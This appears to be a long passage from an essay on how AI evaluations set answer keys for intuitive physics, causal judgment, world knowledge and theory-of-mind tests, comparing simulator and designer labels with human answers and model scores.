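People also make errors that all go in the same direction, so designers can't make a human-like answer key just by adding noise to the engine. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), the psychologist Michael McCloskey described students' predictions about simple motions. Roughly half thought that a ball dropped by someone walking would fall straight down, when in fact it keeps moving forward as it falls. Many also thought that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving. McCloskey compared these ideas to the medieval theory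 of impetus, which held that a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

Some judgments don't fit any simulation, however noisy. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely a single event was, or how likely two events were to happen together. People consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of its events alone. Someone who simulated the scene 100 times and counted the outcomes could not get that result, because every run with both events would also count as a run with the one event. The finding suggests that people sometimes use another method, such as judging how well a description fits the scene.

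People's answers also depend on the task. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, asked people about a ball flying off a pendulum. People's drawings of the ball's path were often wrong and differed from person to person. When they had to catch the ball or release it to hit a target, their choices fitted accurate physics with some uncertainty about the details. The physics was the same in each task, so no single answer describes where people expect the ball to go. A yes-or-no test about contact could therefore give a different result from a test that asked people to draw the path.

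An answer key made by a physics engine is therefore a good record of what happens in the simulated scene from its exact starting point. It is also a reasonable stand-in for what people expect if three conditions hold: small changes to the starting point would not alter the outcome, people have no systematic misconception about that kind of motion, and the question takes a form that people answer well. Designers can check the first condition by rerunning each scene with the objects slightly moved and seeing whether the answer changes. They could discard the scenes where it does, but the test would then leave out situations that people do have to deal with, such as wobbling stacks. Checking the other two conditions requires data from people. So does deciding which event people would say caused another, although CLEVRER, a test about colliding objects, takes its causal labels from the simulation.

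### Possible and impossible events

IntPhys 2 instead shows the whole event, and the viewer judges whether it could happen. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Bordes and colleagues built the test around four principles: permanence (objects continue to exist when out of sight), immutability (they keep their shape and structure), continuity (they move smoothly through space and time) and solidity (they don't pass through one another). The main set has 240 videos for each of the first three principles and 292 for solidity, according to *From Priors to Perception* (2026). At some point in each scene, another object blocks the view or the camera turns away, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

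The designers of this test, not a physics engine, decide which events count as impossible. A game engine can show a ball passing through a brick as easily as a ball bouncing off it. The designers' answer key relies on principles that adults hold firmly, and a centimetre's difference in where the ball started wouldn't change the answers. That is probably why people disagreed with the key on only about 4% to 8% of videos, compared with 10% to 32% in Physion.

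The human accuracy figures for IntPhys 2 are based on the majority verdict of three viewers, which makes people look more reliable than they are individually. If the viewers' errors were independent, a majority accuracy of 96.44% would correspond to about 89% for a single viewer. The viewers first watched ten physically possible videos to learn how normal events looked in the simulator. They found permanence easiest, with a majority accuracy of 100% when the camera was fixed. Immutability with a moving camera was hardest, at 90.44%.

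AI systems did much worse in 2025, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each system's best result from several settings. The best language model that could take video, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.63%, compared with 50% for guessing. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, scored 57.51%. V-JEPA models learn by predicting missing parts of videos. Researchers treat a large prediction error as a sign of surprise, so the model passes an item if its error is larger for the impossible event.

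An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.30% on the original IntPhys test, which covers permanence, constancy of shape and continuity in simple scenes, but 53.75% on IntPhys 2, which builds on the first test and also covers those principles. This is direct evidence that a near-perfect score on one generator need not carry over to another, even when both are meant to measure the same thing. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and Bordes and colleagues think limited memory explains some of the drop, so the cause may not be a lack of physical knowledge.

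Later results are similar. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It did about as well as one trained on more than 1.7 million hours. *PhiZero* (2026) tested whether a newer video model assigned a higher probability to the possible video in each pair. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell possible from impossible videos using the internal activity of models that generate video. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained a similar classifier on V-JEPA 2.

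| System | Method | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | majority of three | 96.44% | Bordes and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes-or-no question | 55.63% | Bordes and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | prediction error | 57.51% | Bordes and colleagues |
| Four video models | prediction error | 50–54% | Su and colleagues |
| PhiZero | probability of each video | 56.34% | *PhiZero* |
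| Video generators | trained classifier | about 55–68% | Esmati and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | trained classifier | 57.9% | Hristov and colleagues |

The trained classifiers had an advantage over the other systems because they learned from labelled examples. None of the systems in the table is among the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so the results don't show that IntPhys 2 is beyond current AI. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested those newer models, comparing the judgments of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others with human ratings of how physically plausible robotics videos were. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest, matching about 71% of the ratings. The wording of the question also matters. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) found that many open models were near chance when asked directly whether a video was plausible, but that more targeted questions improved the judgments of eight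 out of ten models.

Hristov and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error measures surprise at all. In their videos, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform, where it can only stop, or a gap, where it can only keep falling. The videos show both outcomes in both settings. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so on the platform the impossible event, falling through, produced the lower error. With a single cut-off for what counted as surprising, the model was right 80.7% of the time over gaps and 27.1% of the time on platforms. A designer who had thought to test only gaps would have concluded that the model understood support quite well.

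### What four principles leave out

The principles in IntPhys 2 concern solid objects that stay as they are, but much of what people do with their hands changes things. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) sorted the actions in real kitchen recordings by their visible physics. Of the 62 verbs they listed, 26 describe moving or handling rigid objects, such as "lift" and "close". The other 36 cover bending, cutting and breaking (13), liquids and grains (10), soft materials and mixing (7), and heat and friction (6). These counts don't show how often people do each thing, and people probably pick things up and put them down far more often than they knead dough. Still, they suggest that a test restricted to rigid objects would miss a large part of what people ordinarily do in a kitchen.

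*PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another list. It describes a system that helps video models check events against physical rules, which it sorts into 15 families. Solidity, permanence and continuity fit into two of these, one for solid barriers and one for the continuity and presence of objects. Others cover fluids and buoyancy, changes between solid and liquid, breakage, shadows and reflections, and growth.

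The missing situations also include exceptions to the principles. An egg cracked into a pan violates immutability, and sugar seems to violate permanence when it disappears into hot tea. Adults expect this of sugar, though they expect a cup to still be there after someone walks in front of it. A system that had learned "objects never change or vanish" could do very well on IntPhys 2 and still wrongly judge most of what happens in cooking to be impossible. Tools require another kind of knowledge, since a person who sees a knife expects it to cut bread but not the chopping board. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that their set of principles is limited, and Bear and colleagues planned to add fluids, squashy materials and objects with joints to Physion.

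### Do a few laws cover everyday physics?

The best defence of a small set of scenarios is that a few laws govern the physical world. Pouring tea and stacking plates look different, but both depend on gravity and contact forces. If a system has learned the underlying laws, it should do well on scenes its designer never thought of, and the choice of scenarios should hardly matter. Bear and colleagues make this argument and support it by training models on seven of the eight Physion scenario types and testing them on the eighth. Models that worked from video did only about one percentage point worse than when they had trained on all eight, a difference that was not statistically significant. The particle models lost more, but little compared with their overall accuracy.

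However, the video models had little accuracy to lose, since the best of them averaged about 64%. A one-point drop could mean either that they had learned general laws or that they had learned very little from any of the scenes. The particle models are better evidence because they came close to human accuracy.

When the researchers trained DPI on just one type of scene, it transferred poorly to most of the others. Training on almost any single type was enough for collisions, but DPI did badly on dominoes, stacks and cloth unless it had trained on them. Both results make sense if scenes share parts, since seven types of scene contain most of the pushing, resting and falling that occurs in the eighth, while one type contains only some of it. They suggest that a designer who includes a wide range of scenes can probably omit one that resembles the rest without much harm. We can infer much less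 about omitting boiling water, because nothing in the other scenes behaves like it. All eight types also used the same simulator, the same toy-block style and the same question about contact.

V-JEPA's score fell almost to chance from IntPhys to IntPhys 2, which is a further problem for the defence. The scenes changed between the two tests, but the physical principles hardly did. A system that had learned the principles in a general form, and could remember hidden objects for long enough, should have kept most of its accuracy. An evaluator who relies on the few-laws argument has to assume that the system has learned the laws, which the test was supposed to establish.

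The argument is also about the physical world. Even if a handful of laws determine where every ball lands, people's expectations don't follow from those laws in the same way. The students were wrong about the falling ball even though they had caught and dropped balls all their lives. A designer could generalise from a few scenes to what will happen in many others, but less safely to what people expect in them.

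### Changing the engine or its laws

Engines differ in how they handle contact and friction, and designers can change the laws an engine applies. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much results depend on these choices.

*VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to write a program that recreated a moving scene from two of its frames. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this with five different graphics and animation tools. The scores for visual similarity varied from tool to tool, but the same scenes tended to be hard with every tool. The difficulty rankings for the different tools had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. This is weak evidence that answer keys would stay the same under a different physics engine, because the study varied the tool in which the model wrote its program, not the engine that produced the original scenes. Two of the tools,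 SVG and Manim, have no built-in physics, so the agreement may largely reflect how much movement there was to reproduce. A more direct test would run the same starting scenes in several engines and count how often the outcomes differed. Most of the differences would probably come from scenes where an object is close to tipping, since a tiny change can reverse the outcome.

*InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) generates videos in which the physical laws can differ from those on Earth. Gravity can be reversed or weakened, friction and bounciness altered, and objects slowed as if in thick air or pushed sideways as they move. In one task, models must identify which law, if any, differs from normal conditions on Earth. When the physics had changed, the open model Qwen3.8-27B still chose "no change" 63.69% of the time with frames from the video and 94.76% without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6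 Sol did so 10.05% of the time with frames and 44.25% without. A model can therefore answer correctly about ordinary physics from familiarity with the usual laws, making little use of the video. People also rely on such familiarity, but they would presumably notice if a ball fell upwards.

The ranking of the models also depends on the mix of scenes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on this task and Qwen3.8-27B scored 46%. About 35% of the questions involved normal physics. The published figures imply that Qwen was right on about 91% of those questions and Sol on only about 37%, because Sol often reported a change when there was none. On the altered scenes, Sol was right 59% of the time and Qwen 21%. If normal physics made up 95% of the questions, which is closer to everyday life, Qwen would score about 87% and Sol about 38%. The designers had good reason to include so many altered scenes, since they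 wanted to know whether models use what they see. But reading the scores as a ranking of everyday physical understanding would put the two models in the wrong order, even if every answer in the key were correct.

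## When people disagree with the answer key, which is right?

A physics engine can compute whether two blocks will collide, but not which earlier event was responsible for the collision. CLEVRER, a test made of short simulated videos, includes questions about responsibility as well as motion, so its designers had to write a separate rule for the answers about responsibility. Each video lasts about five seconds and shows up to five plain cubes, spheres and cylinders moving across a flat surface. The questions cover what is in the scene, what was responsible for an event, what will happen next and what would happen if something were different.

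CLEVRER's questions about responsibility involve three types of event: an object enters the scene, an object leaves it, or two objects collide. The designers count an earlier event as responsible for a later one if the two share at least one object. If a red ball rolls in and hits a blue cube, for example, the ball's entrance is responsible for the collision, which seems reasonable. But the rule ignores how much difference the earlier event made. If the ball had brushed against a green cylinder on its way without changing course, that contact would also count as responsible for the collision with the cube.

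### What people count as a cause

In *CLEVRER-Humans*, Mao, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the rule with human judgments on 50 of the original videos. Only the labels changed, so any difference had to come from the key and not from coverage or frequencies. People rated how responsible one event was for another on a five-point scale, from "not responsible at all" to "extremely responsible". The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a causal link.

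People accepted 62% of the links that followed from the rule, and the rule included 96% of the links that people accepted. So for every 100 links people accepted, the rule gave about 155 (96 ÷ 0.62), 59 of which people rejected. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would get full marks on these questions, even though people would reject more than a third of the causes it named.

In one video, a rubber sphere leaves the scene, and the answer key lists the presence of a metal sphere as responsible. People disagreed with the key here; the rubber sphere would have left anyway, and it had hit a grey cube on its way out. In another video, a rubber cube collides with a green object, and the key lists the presence of a cyan object as responsible. Mao and colleagues suggest that people saw a collision with the cyan object as a more direct cause than its mere presence.

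The metal sphere might suggest a better rule, that an event is a cause only if the later event would not have happened without it. Mao and colleagues tested such a rule by removing the objects in the earlier event, except any that were also in the later one, and checking whether the later event still happened. (The paper prints the condition backwards, counting an event as a cause if the later one still happens without it, which contradicts the counterfactual theory it describes.) People accepted 61% of the links that this rule identified, about the same as before, but the rule identified only 54% of the links that people accepted.

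Such a rule can miss an obvious cause. In an invented example, a red ball knocks a cube out of the scene a moment before a blue ball would have done the same. The cube would have left even without the red ball, so the red ball's hit doesn't count as a cause under the rule, although anyone watching would say it was one.

The counterfactual figures are only rough because the published percentages conflict. The 54% and 61% together imply that the counterfactual rule gives about 89 links for every 100 that people accept, but the paper's figures for the overlap between the two rules imply about 186. Mao and colleagues also report that no combination of the two rules came close to human judgment, but their figures for this contain an error too. A combination that accepts every link either rule gives must include at least the 96% that CLEVRER's rule includes on its own, yet the paper reports 62%.

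The results also depend on the researchers' choice of cut-off. When they asked participants to choose one, the average was 3.6, between two points on the scale. With a cut-off of 3, people would have accepted at least as many of the rule's links, and probably more. The researchers also think their wording partly explains why CLEVRER's rule came closer to people's answers than the counterfactual one did, since they asked what was "responsible for" an event, as CLEVRER does.

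### Events that the designers had not listed

CLEVRER's three types of event also limit what a question can be about. To find out which events people would mention themselves, Mao and colleagues took the 100 videos with the most collisions and gave people sentences to complete. One was "____ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". In others, people were given an event and filled in its cause. Each new answer could then be used to start another sentence, so the descriptions came to include events beyond CLEVRER's original ones.

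This produced 1,724 descriptions, 740 about single objects and 984 about pairs. Many fitted none of the three types. Some described an object starting to spin, slowing down, changing direction or stopping. Others described two objects moving together, or one pushing another into a third. People also offered explanations that are barely events, such as a cube being in the way, an object being aimed at another, or a collision that *didn't* happen. One participant wrote that a cube "was pushed by an unknown and unseen force", presumably because it was already moving when it came into view. That is a sensible inference about what happened before the video began, but a list of visible events would leave it out.

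The designers could have added a rule for each of these, but every rule would need its own threshold, such as how much speed a ball must lose before it has "slowed down". Mao and colleagues doubted that such thresholds would match what people perceive. Words that look like synonyms can also describe different motions. If one object "bumps into" another, the first was usually moving faster.

They used the descriptions to train a model that proposed events for many more videos. People then removed the wrong events and rated the causal links between the rest, which produced 1,413 new questions. Video models that had done very well on CLEVRER did badly on these. The best of them, ALOE, classified 98.5% of the answer options correctly on CLEVRER's own questions about responsibility but 54.0% on the new ones, where always answering "no" would have scored 50.7%. Disagreement between people and the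 answer key can't explain all of this drop, because the new questions also contained many words that were absent from the models' training data. The 50-video comparison is better evidence because only the source of the labels changed.

People judged 84.5% of the new options correctly, so individuals depart fairly often even from a key based on human ratings. The researchers' own judgments also shaped the key. A third of the videos each rater saw came from a small set the researchers had labelled themselves, and a rater's answers were accepted only if they were close to the researchers' own. A check like this is hard to avoid with paid online raters, who may click at random, but it also removes some people who took the task seriously and disagreed with the researchers.

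### When people get it wrong

CLEVRER's rule was easy to fault because nothing in the simulation determines who or what was responsible, so human judgment is the obvious authority. For many questions about everyday life, human judgment is less obviously the authority. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) introduced EWoK, a test of whether language models can tell which context makes a sentence plausible. In an invented example, "Lena can reach the cup" fits "The cup is next to Lena" better than "The cup is on the roof". The test has 880 templates in 11 domains, ranging from social interactions to spatial relations. Each template has about five sets of fillers, which gives 4,374 items.

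People's answers matched the key with an accuracy of 0.951. Ivanova and colleagues looked into the mismatches and found two quite different causes.

In one item, the program filled a template with a pair that didn't suit it, a large cooler inside a car. A car has windows, so the cooler isn't hidden as it would be in a closed box. The designers had written the template for objects and containers in general, and its answer failed for this pair. People who disagreed with the key had noticed something the designers missed, much like the readers who would look for Maya's ice cream in the freezer.

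The other cause was human error. Some people thought that if something is to the north of you and you turn round, it is then to the south, when in fact it stays to the north whichever way you face. Turning round does put a bakery that was in front of you behind you, and people seem to have applied the same reversal to the compass.

Ivanova and colleagues concluded that human data does not replace the key, and these two items support that conclusion. Adopting the majority answer everywhere would correct the cooler item, but could introduce a mistake about the compass wherever most people made it. Ignoring people's answers would avoid that mistake but leave the cooler item wrong. Disagreement shows that an item needs checking, but somebody still has to read it and work out who is right. This would be manageable on EWoK, where people and the key differ on a little over 200 items if the accuracy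 figure is based on one pooled answer per item.

The choice of standard matters most in the domain that EWoK calls physical dynamics, where people's accuracy was only 0.833 and the best language model's was 0.920. The model did better than people by the answer key, but its score would be lower if people's answers were the standard. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the model agreed with people on at most 91.3% of items. That would happen if all of its errors, on 8.0% of items, were among the 16.7% that people got wrong, so that they differed only on the other 8.7%. If the model and people never got the same item wrong, they agreed on 75.3%. The two accuracy figures don't show where in that range their agreement fell.

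EWoK's human accuracy is also somewhat inflated, since the researchers excluded raters who agreed poorly with the others. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it also makes people appear to agree more than they do.

The compass example also favours the designers, because anyone with a map can check the answer. It is harder to say what would show that most people are wrong about whether one person was helping another. A test that covers both spatial relations and social interactions probably shouldn't give the answer key the same authority on both.

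### The case for using human answers

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, take nearly the opposite position. They argue that if a test is meant to show whether an AI system is human-like, its correct answers should come from people. They also ran a study of how well published labels match what people say.

The researchers drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmark tasks in which every item had a single correct answer. They recruited 117 people online and collected 2,685 responses, about ten per item. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with each option, or where an item fell between two extremes such as "not ironic" and "ironic". They then rated their confidence. To compare these ratings with the labels, the researchers took each person's highest-rated option or, on two-option tasks with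 one slider, the side of the midpoint they had chosen.

| Task | Answer options | Responses that matched the label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
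| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 3 | 45% |

The average over the nine tasks was 69.7%. Seven came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many volunteers wrote. *Human Tests for Machine Models* (2025), a study of how it came about, found that contributors relied on their own lay understandings of language, cognition and intelligence. It isn't surprising that other people often disagreed with them.

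The 69.7% is an average over individual responses, so it doesn't show how often *most* people disagreed with a label. In a two-option task with 73% agreement, for example, 73% of people might agree with the label on every item, and the majority answer would always match the key. But if everyone agreed with the label on 46% of items and just under half did on the other 54%, the majority would disagree with the key on that 54%. So *e*, the share of items on which the key differs from the most common human answer, could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.54. An evaluator would have to check the items one by one to determine it.

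Ying and colleagues describe the lowest figure, 45% for supportive remarks, as below chance, which they give as 50%. But the task had three options (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so guessing would be right about a third of the time. They also turned ratings into answers by cutting the slider into thirds, so a person who chose 66 counted as calling a remark neutral, while one who chose 67 counted as calling it supportive. That conversion may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, and people gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness.

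People's answers varied for several reasons. Some found "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" ironic, and others didn't. In another item, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why. The label is "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also thought that "be safe" and "secure" were very likely answers, so they disagreed more with the idea that only one option could be right than with one another.

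The confidence ratings helped to separate these cases from plain uncertainty. People were often sure of a middling rating. On some items about irony and fantasy worlds, they gathered at both ends of the scale with high confidence. Ying and colleagues compare this to The Dress, a photograph that some people see as one pair of colours and others as another, so that the population looks uncertain as a whole even though hardly anyone in it is. They also warn that answers can vary because people understood a badly worded question in different ways. A benchmark should record real disagreement and try to remove disagreement caused by poor wording.

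### Scoring against one answer or a spread of answers

Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a system's answers with the spread of people's. Two invented items show how much difference this makes.

In the first item, a neighbour borrowed Priya's ladder a month ago and still has it, and the question is why. The label is "forgot". Suppose 60% of people agree, 30% say the neighbour is still using it and 10% say the neighbour means to keep it. In the other item, a bakery is north of Leo, he turns round, and the question is where the bakery is now. The label is "north", but suppose only 40% of people agree and 60% say "south".

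The distance in the table is the total variation distance between the system's proportions and people's, the same measure used to calculate *d* earlier. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

| System | Ladder: score against the label | Ladder: distance from people | Bakery: score against the label | Bakery: distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the labelled answer | 100% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.60 |
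| Always gives the most common human answer | 100% | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Gives each answer as often as people do | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

On the ladder item, scoring against the label penalises the third system for giving answers that 40% of people would give. Scoring against the spread of people's answers seems fairer, and it separates bad answers from slightly unusual ones. A system that always said "still using it" and one that always said "means to keep it" would both score zero against the label, but the first would be 0.70 away from people's answers and the second 0.90 away.

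On the bakery item, the same method gives a perfect score to a system that is wrong 60% of the time. The method is suitable for testing how well a system predicts what people will say, but not for choosing a system for navigation.

There is some evidence that single labels make systems look worse on ambiguous material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 language models and human coders classified texts. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models agreed with a held-out coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. A benchmark that used that one coder's answers as its key would have counted much of the ambiguity as model error.

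Evaluators can measure the difference between two spreads in several ways, and the choice can affect the result. Ying and colleagues mention the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers, where *p* is the share of people who give an answer and *q* is the system's share. For a system that says "forgot" 90% of the time and each of the other answers 5% of the time, the divergence is about 0.36 (with natural logarithms). A system that always says "forgot" is still fairly sensible, but its divergence is infinite because it never gives two answers that some people do give.

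They also suggest the Wasserstein distance, which suits slider ratings because it accounts for how far apart the ratings are. It is the average distance the system's ratings would have to move to match people's. If half of people rate a remark 20 and half rate it 80, a system that always answers 50 has the right average but is 30 points away on this measure.

All of these comparisons need many human answers. Suppose 60% of a population would choose the first of two options, and an evaluator asks ten people. The sample proportion will differ from the true figure by about 0.12 on average, so even a system that matched the population exactly would appear to be off by about that much. With 100 people per item, the error falls to about 0.04, but a test the size of BigToM, with 5,000 items, would then need half a million answers. Ying and colleagues accept that cost is a limitation and that online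 recruitment introduces its own biases.

A system can also match the spread of people's answers on every item without resembling any person. People who distrust Priya's neighbour will probably distrust the next borrower too, so their answers to different items are related. A system that picked each answer at random in the right proportions would give a suspicious answer about one borrower and a trusting answer about the next for no reason. Ying and colleagues therefore want systems to be consistent when they answer as a particular person or group would, and want the overall spread to come from many such individuals.

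### Human-like and human-level answers

The two positions are partly about different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A human-level system is correct as often as people are, while a human-like system answers as people do, including when they are wrong or divided. Ying and colleagues limit their argument to claims that a system is human-like. They say that copying human errors may do harm in tasks with a norm of correctness, such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

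When a question has an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, a claim that a system is human-level should be tested against the answer key, once someone has removed items like the cooler in the car. People's accuracy sets the level to reach. A claim that a system is human-like should be tested against people's answers, even on the same items. Both kinds of knowledge can be useful in one product. An app that gives walking directions has to know that the bakery is still to the north, but it would also help to know that some users will expect it to be to the south, so that the app can say "behind you" instead. The Physion clips that most people got wrong are good tests of whether a system predicts human expectations, but poor tests of whether it can predict where objects go.

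If the answer depends on what people think, as with irony or with which event was responsible for a collision, even a claim of human-level performance has to be tested against human answers. A sensible test is whether the system agrees with a group's pooled judgment as often as a typical individual does. On CLEVRER-Humans, that would mean matching the group on about 84.5% of options. A system that scored 100% would predict the group's judgment better than individuals do, but it would not reproduce their errors or disagreements.

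Many tests contain both sorts of question. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a case study of models that take images as well as text, separates the two in a benchmark by how well human annotators agreed on each question. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The question of whether an item was political, for example, had an alpha of 0.81 and went into the agreed set. The study scores models against the majority answer on agreed questions and against the spread of human answers on disputed ones.

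This would work well for the ladder, but agreement alone can't identify the questions whose answers don't depend on what people think. If 95% of people said that the bakery was now to the south, the item would go into the agreed set with the wrong answer as its key. An evaluator would also have to check, for each item, whether anything other than human opinion could show that the majority was wrong. That is possible for most physical scenarios but doubtful for many social and moral ones.

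Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports on an article in *Science* whose authors think that evaluators still focus too much on whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. An evaluator who agreed could stop reporting human scores. But a test that asked whether a remark was ironic or who was to blame for an accident would still need an answer key, and its designer would have to get the answers from people or make them up.

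## Do story templates capture how people understand other minds?

It is easier to determine where someone will look for a moved object than whether a remark was ironic, so a designer can write an answer key for the first question without surveying anyone. This helps explain why programs have generated so many stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first such story in 1983. It has the same plot as the Sally–Anne task, with a boy called Maxi and some chocolate. If Maxi had watched the chocolate being moved, a child could predict where he will look just by knowing where it is, without thinking about Maxi. Because Maxi has a false belief, a child who answers with the chocolate's real location is wrong. These stories use false beliefs because they show whether a child is considering what the character believes, whether or not such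 beliefs are common. In a related task from 1987, called unexpected contents, a child learns that a crayon box holds sweets, then predicts what a newcomer will think is inside.

### From one story to thousands

Machine-learning researchers already had a simulator that suited these stories, in which people walk between rooms and pick things up. A team at Facebook had used it to generate bAbI, a set of toy reading tasks released in 2015. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) adapted the format to false beliefs. A year later Le, Boureau and Nickel released ToMi, in which characters can only enter a room, leave a room, or move an object into a container.

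In one ToMi story, Carter and Abigail enter the porch, a potato is in a green suitcase, Abigail goes to the hall, and Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. The question is where Abigail will look for the potato, and the answer is the suitcase. Gandhi and colleagues complain that such stories don't make clear what each person can see. The version they print doesn't say that the suitcase is on the porch, so the reader has to assume that Abigail saw the potato.

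Stories like this rarely require theory of mind unless the designer arranges it. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined ToMi's three actions at random and counted the stories with at least one question whose answer depended on which person it was about. The share rose from 13% with two people and two moves to 31.5% with four of each. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 22%, which doesn't match its table.) Between 5% and 9% of questions had an answer that differed from reality, compared with nearly 30% in the program by Nadgir and colleagues.

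As with the altered scenes in InfiniteWorld, the mix of true-belief and false-belief questions can decide which model scores higher. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports results on a reworded ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief ones, while GPT-4o scored 38.5% and 80.5%. On an even split, o1-preview leads by 68% to 59.5%. If false-belief questions made up 10% of the total, slightly more than in the random stories, GPT-4o would lead by about 76% to 42%. Some of o1-preview's errors may come from stories that are unclear about who saw what.

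### BigToM's causal graph

For BigToM, GPT-4 filled in a causal graph that runs from perception to belief, and from belief and desire to action. In one example, Mei, a pearl diver, wants a pearl for her grandmother and believes that a promising oyster contains one. An octopus then opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty. GPT-4 supplied one sentence in which Mei notices this and another in which she doesn't. It also supplied her action in each case, which is to search for another oyster if she noticed and to dive for this one if she didn't.

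The questions follow the graph forward or backward. Forward questions are about what Mei believes or will do, given what she perceives. Backward questions are about what she believes, given her action. There are 24 conditions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), which combine these three inferences with whether Mei notices the event, whether her initial belief is stated, and whether the event involves the octopus or is irrelevant, such as a passing shoal of fish. The 25th condition is only a question about her initial belief.

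To predict an action, a system has to consider each belief the character might hold:

P(action) = sum over beliefs of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | perception).

Inferring a belief from an action depends on how likely the action would be under each belief. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mei noticed the octopus, and that she dives 95% of the time if she expects a pearl and 5% of the time if she knows the oyster is empty. An onlooker who sees her dive should then be 95% sure that she expects a pearl. But people often have more than one reason to act. If Mei also sold shells and would dive for an empty oyster 40% of the time, the figure would fall to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. The answer key treats the dive as conclusive because the template gives each character a single goal.

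Twenty participants matched the answer key on 72% of backward questions with a false belief and 82% of those with a true one. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty about whether the character had found out about the change. GPT-4 had more trouble with backward questions. Without an example to follow, it answered both the noticed and unnoticed versions correctly for at least 90% of forward questions about belief, but only 40% of backward ones.

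Two hundred online participants rated stories for clarity and ambiguity, and they gave BigToM much higher marks than SocialIQA, a test written by paid online workers, and slightly higher marks than stories written by researchers. But they rated only forward questions about belief, and one published backward item is much less clear. A neighbour swaps Azola's parcel, which holds a book, for one that holds a scarf. Azola then fetches the original parcel, and the question is whether she believes "the package" contains the book or the scarf. The keyed answer is the scarf, presumably because fetching the original shows that she knows about the swap. A reader who took "the package" to mean the one in her hands would choose the book and be marked wrong.

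### ExploreToM's belief tracker

Sclar and colleagues' generator, ExploreToM, returns to stories about moved objects but allows many more actions, nine in all. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, or change its state. They can also share news or chat about a topic, either privately or with everyone present. Two modifiers let a character watch an action in secret or miss it through distraction.

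Like the program by Nadgir and colleagues, ExploreToM tracks people's beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs, using rules that the designers wrote for each action. For example, when Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone there learns that she has gone. People elsewhere still believe she is there until someone tells them otherwise, and the people in the kitchen expect them to believe this. Writing such rules is slow, so the designers let one rule cover many events. Peeling an apple and coating it in chocolate both change something visible, so a language model can choose either event for the story without affecting the answer.

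The program then searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. It builds each story three actions at a time, favouring the partial story with the lowest *g* + *h*. *g* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h* is a penalty of up to 0.1 that increases as fewer random continuations contain the requested numbers of people and events.

Across 18 sets of permitted actions, the lowest accuracy was 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, each on a different set. GPT-4o scored 61% on a broader sample of questions about stories chosen to be hard for it. The program can therefore find hard stories, but the 9% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-4o misunderstands people. GPT-4o also did worse on questions with the same answer for every character (37%) than on those where the answer depended on the character (58%). Much of the difficulty was evidently in keeping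 track of events, as Yi and colleagues found with other benchmarks.

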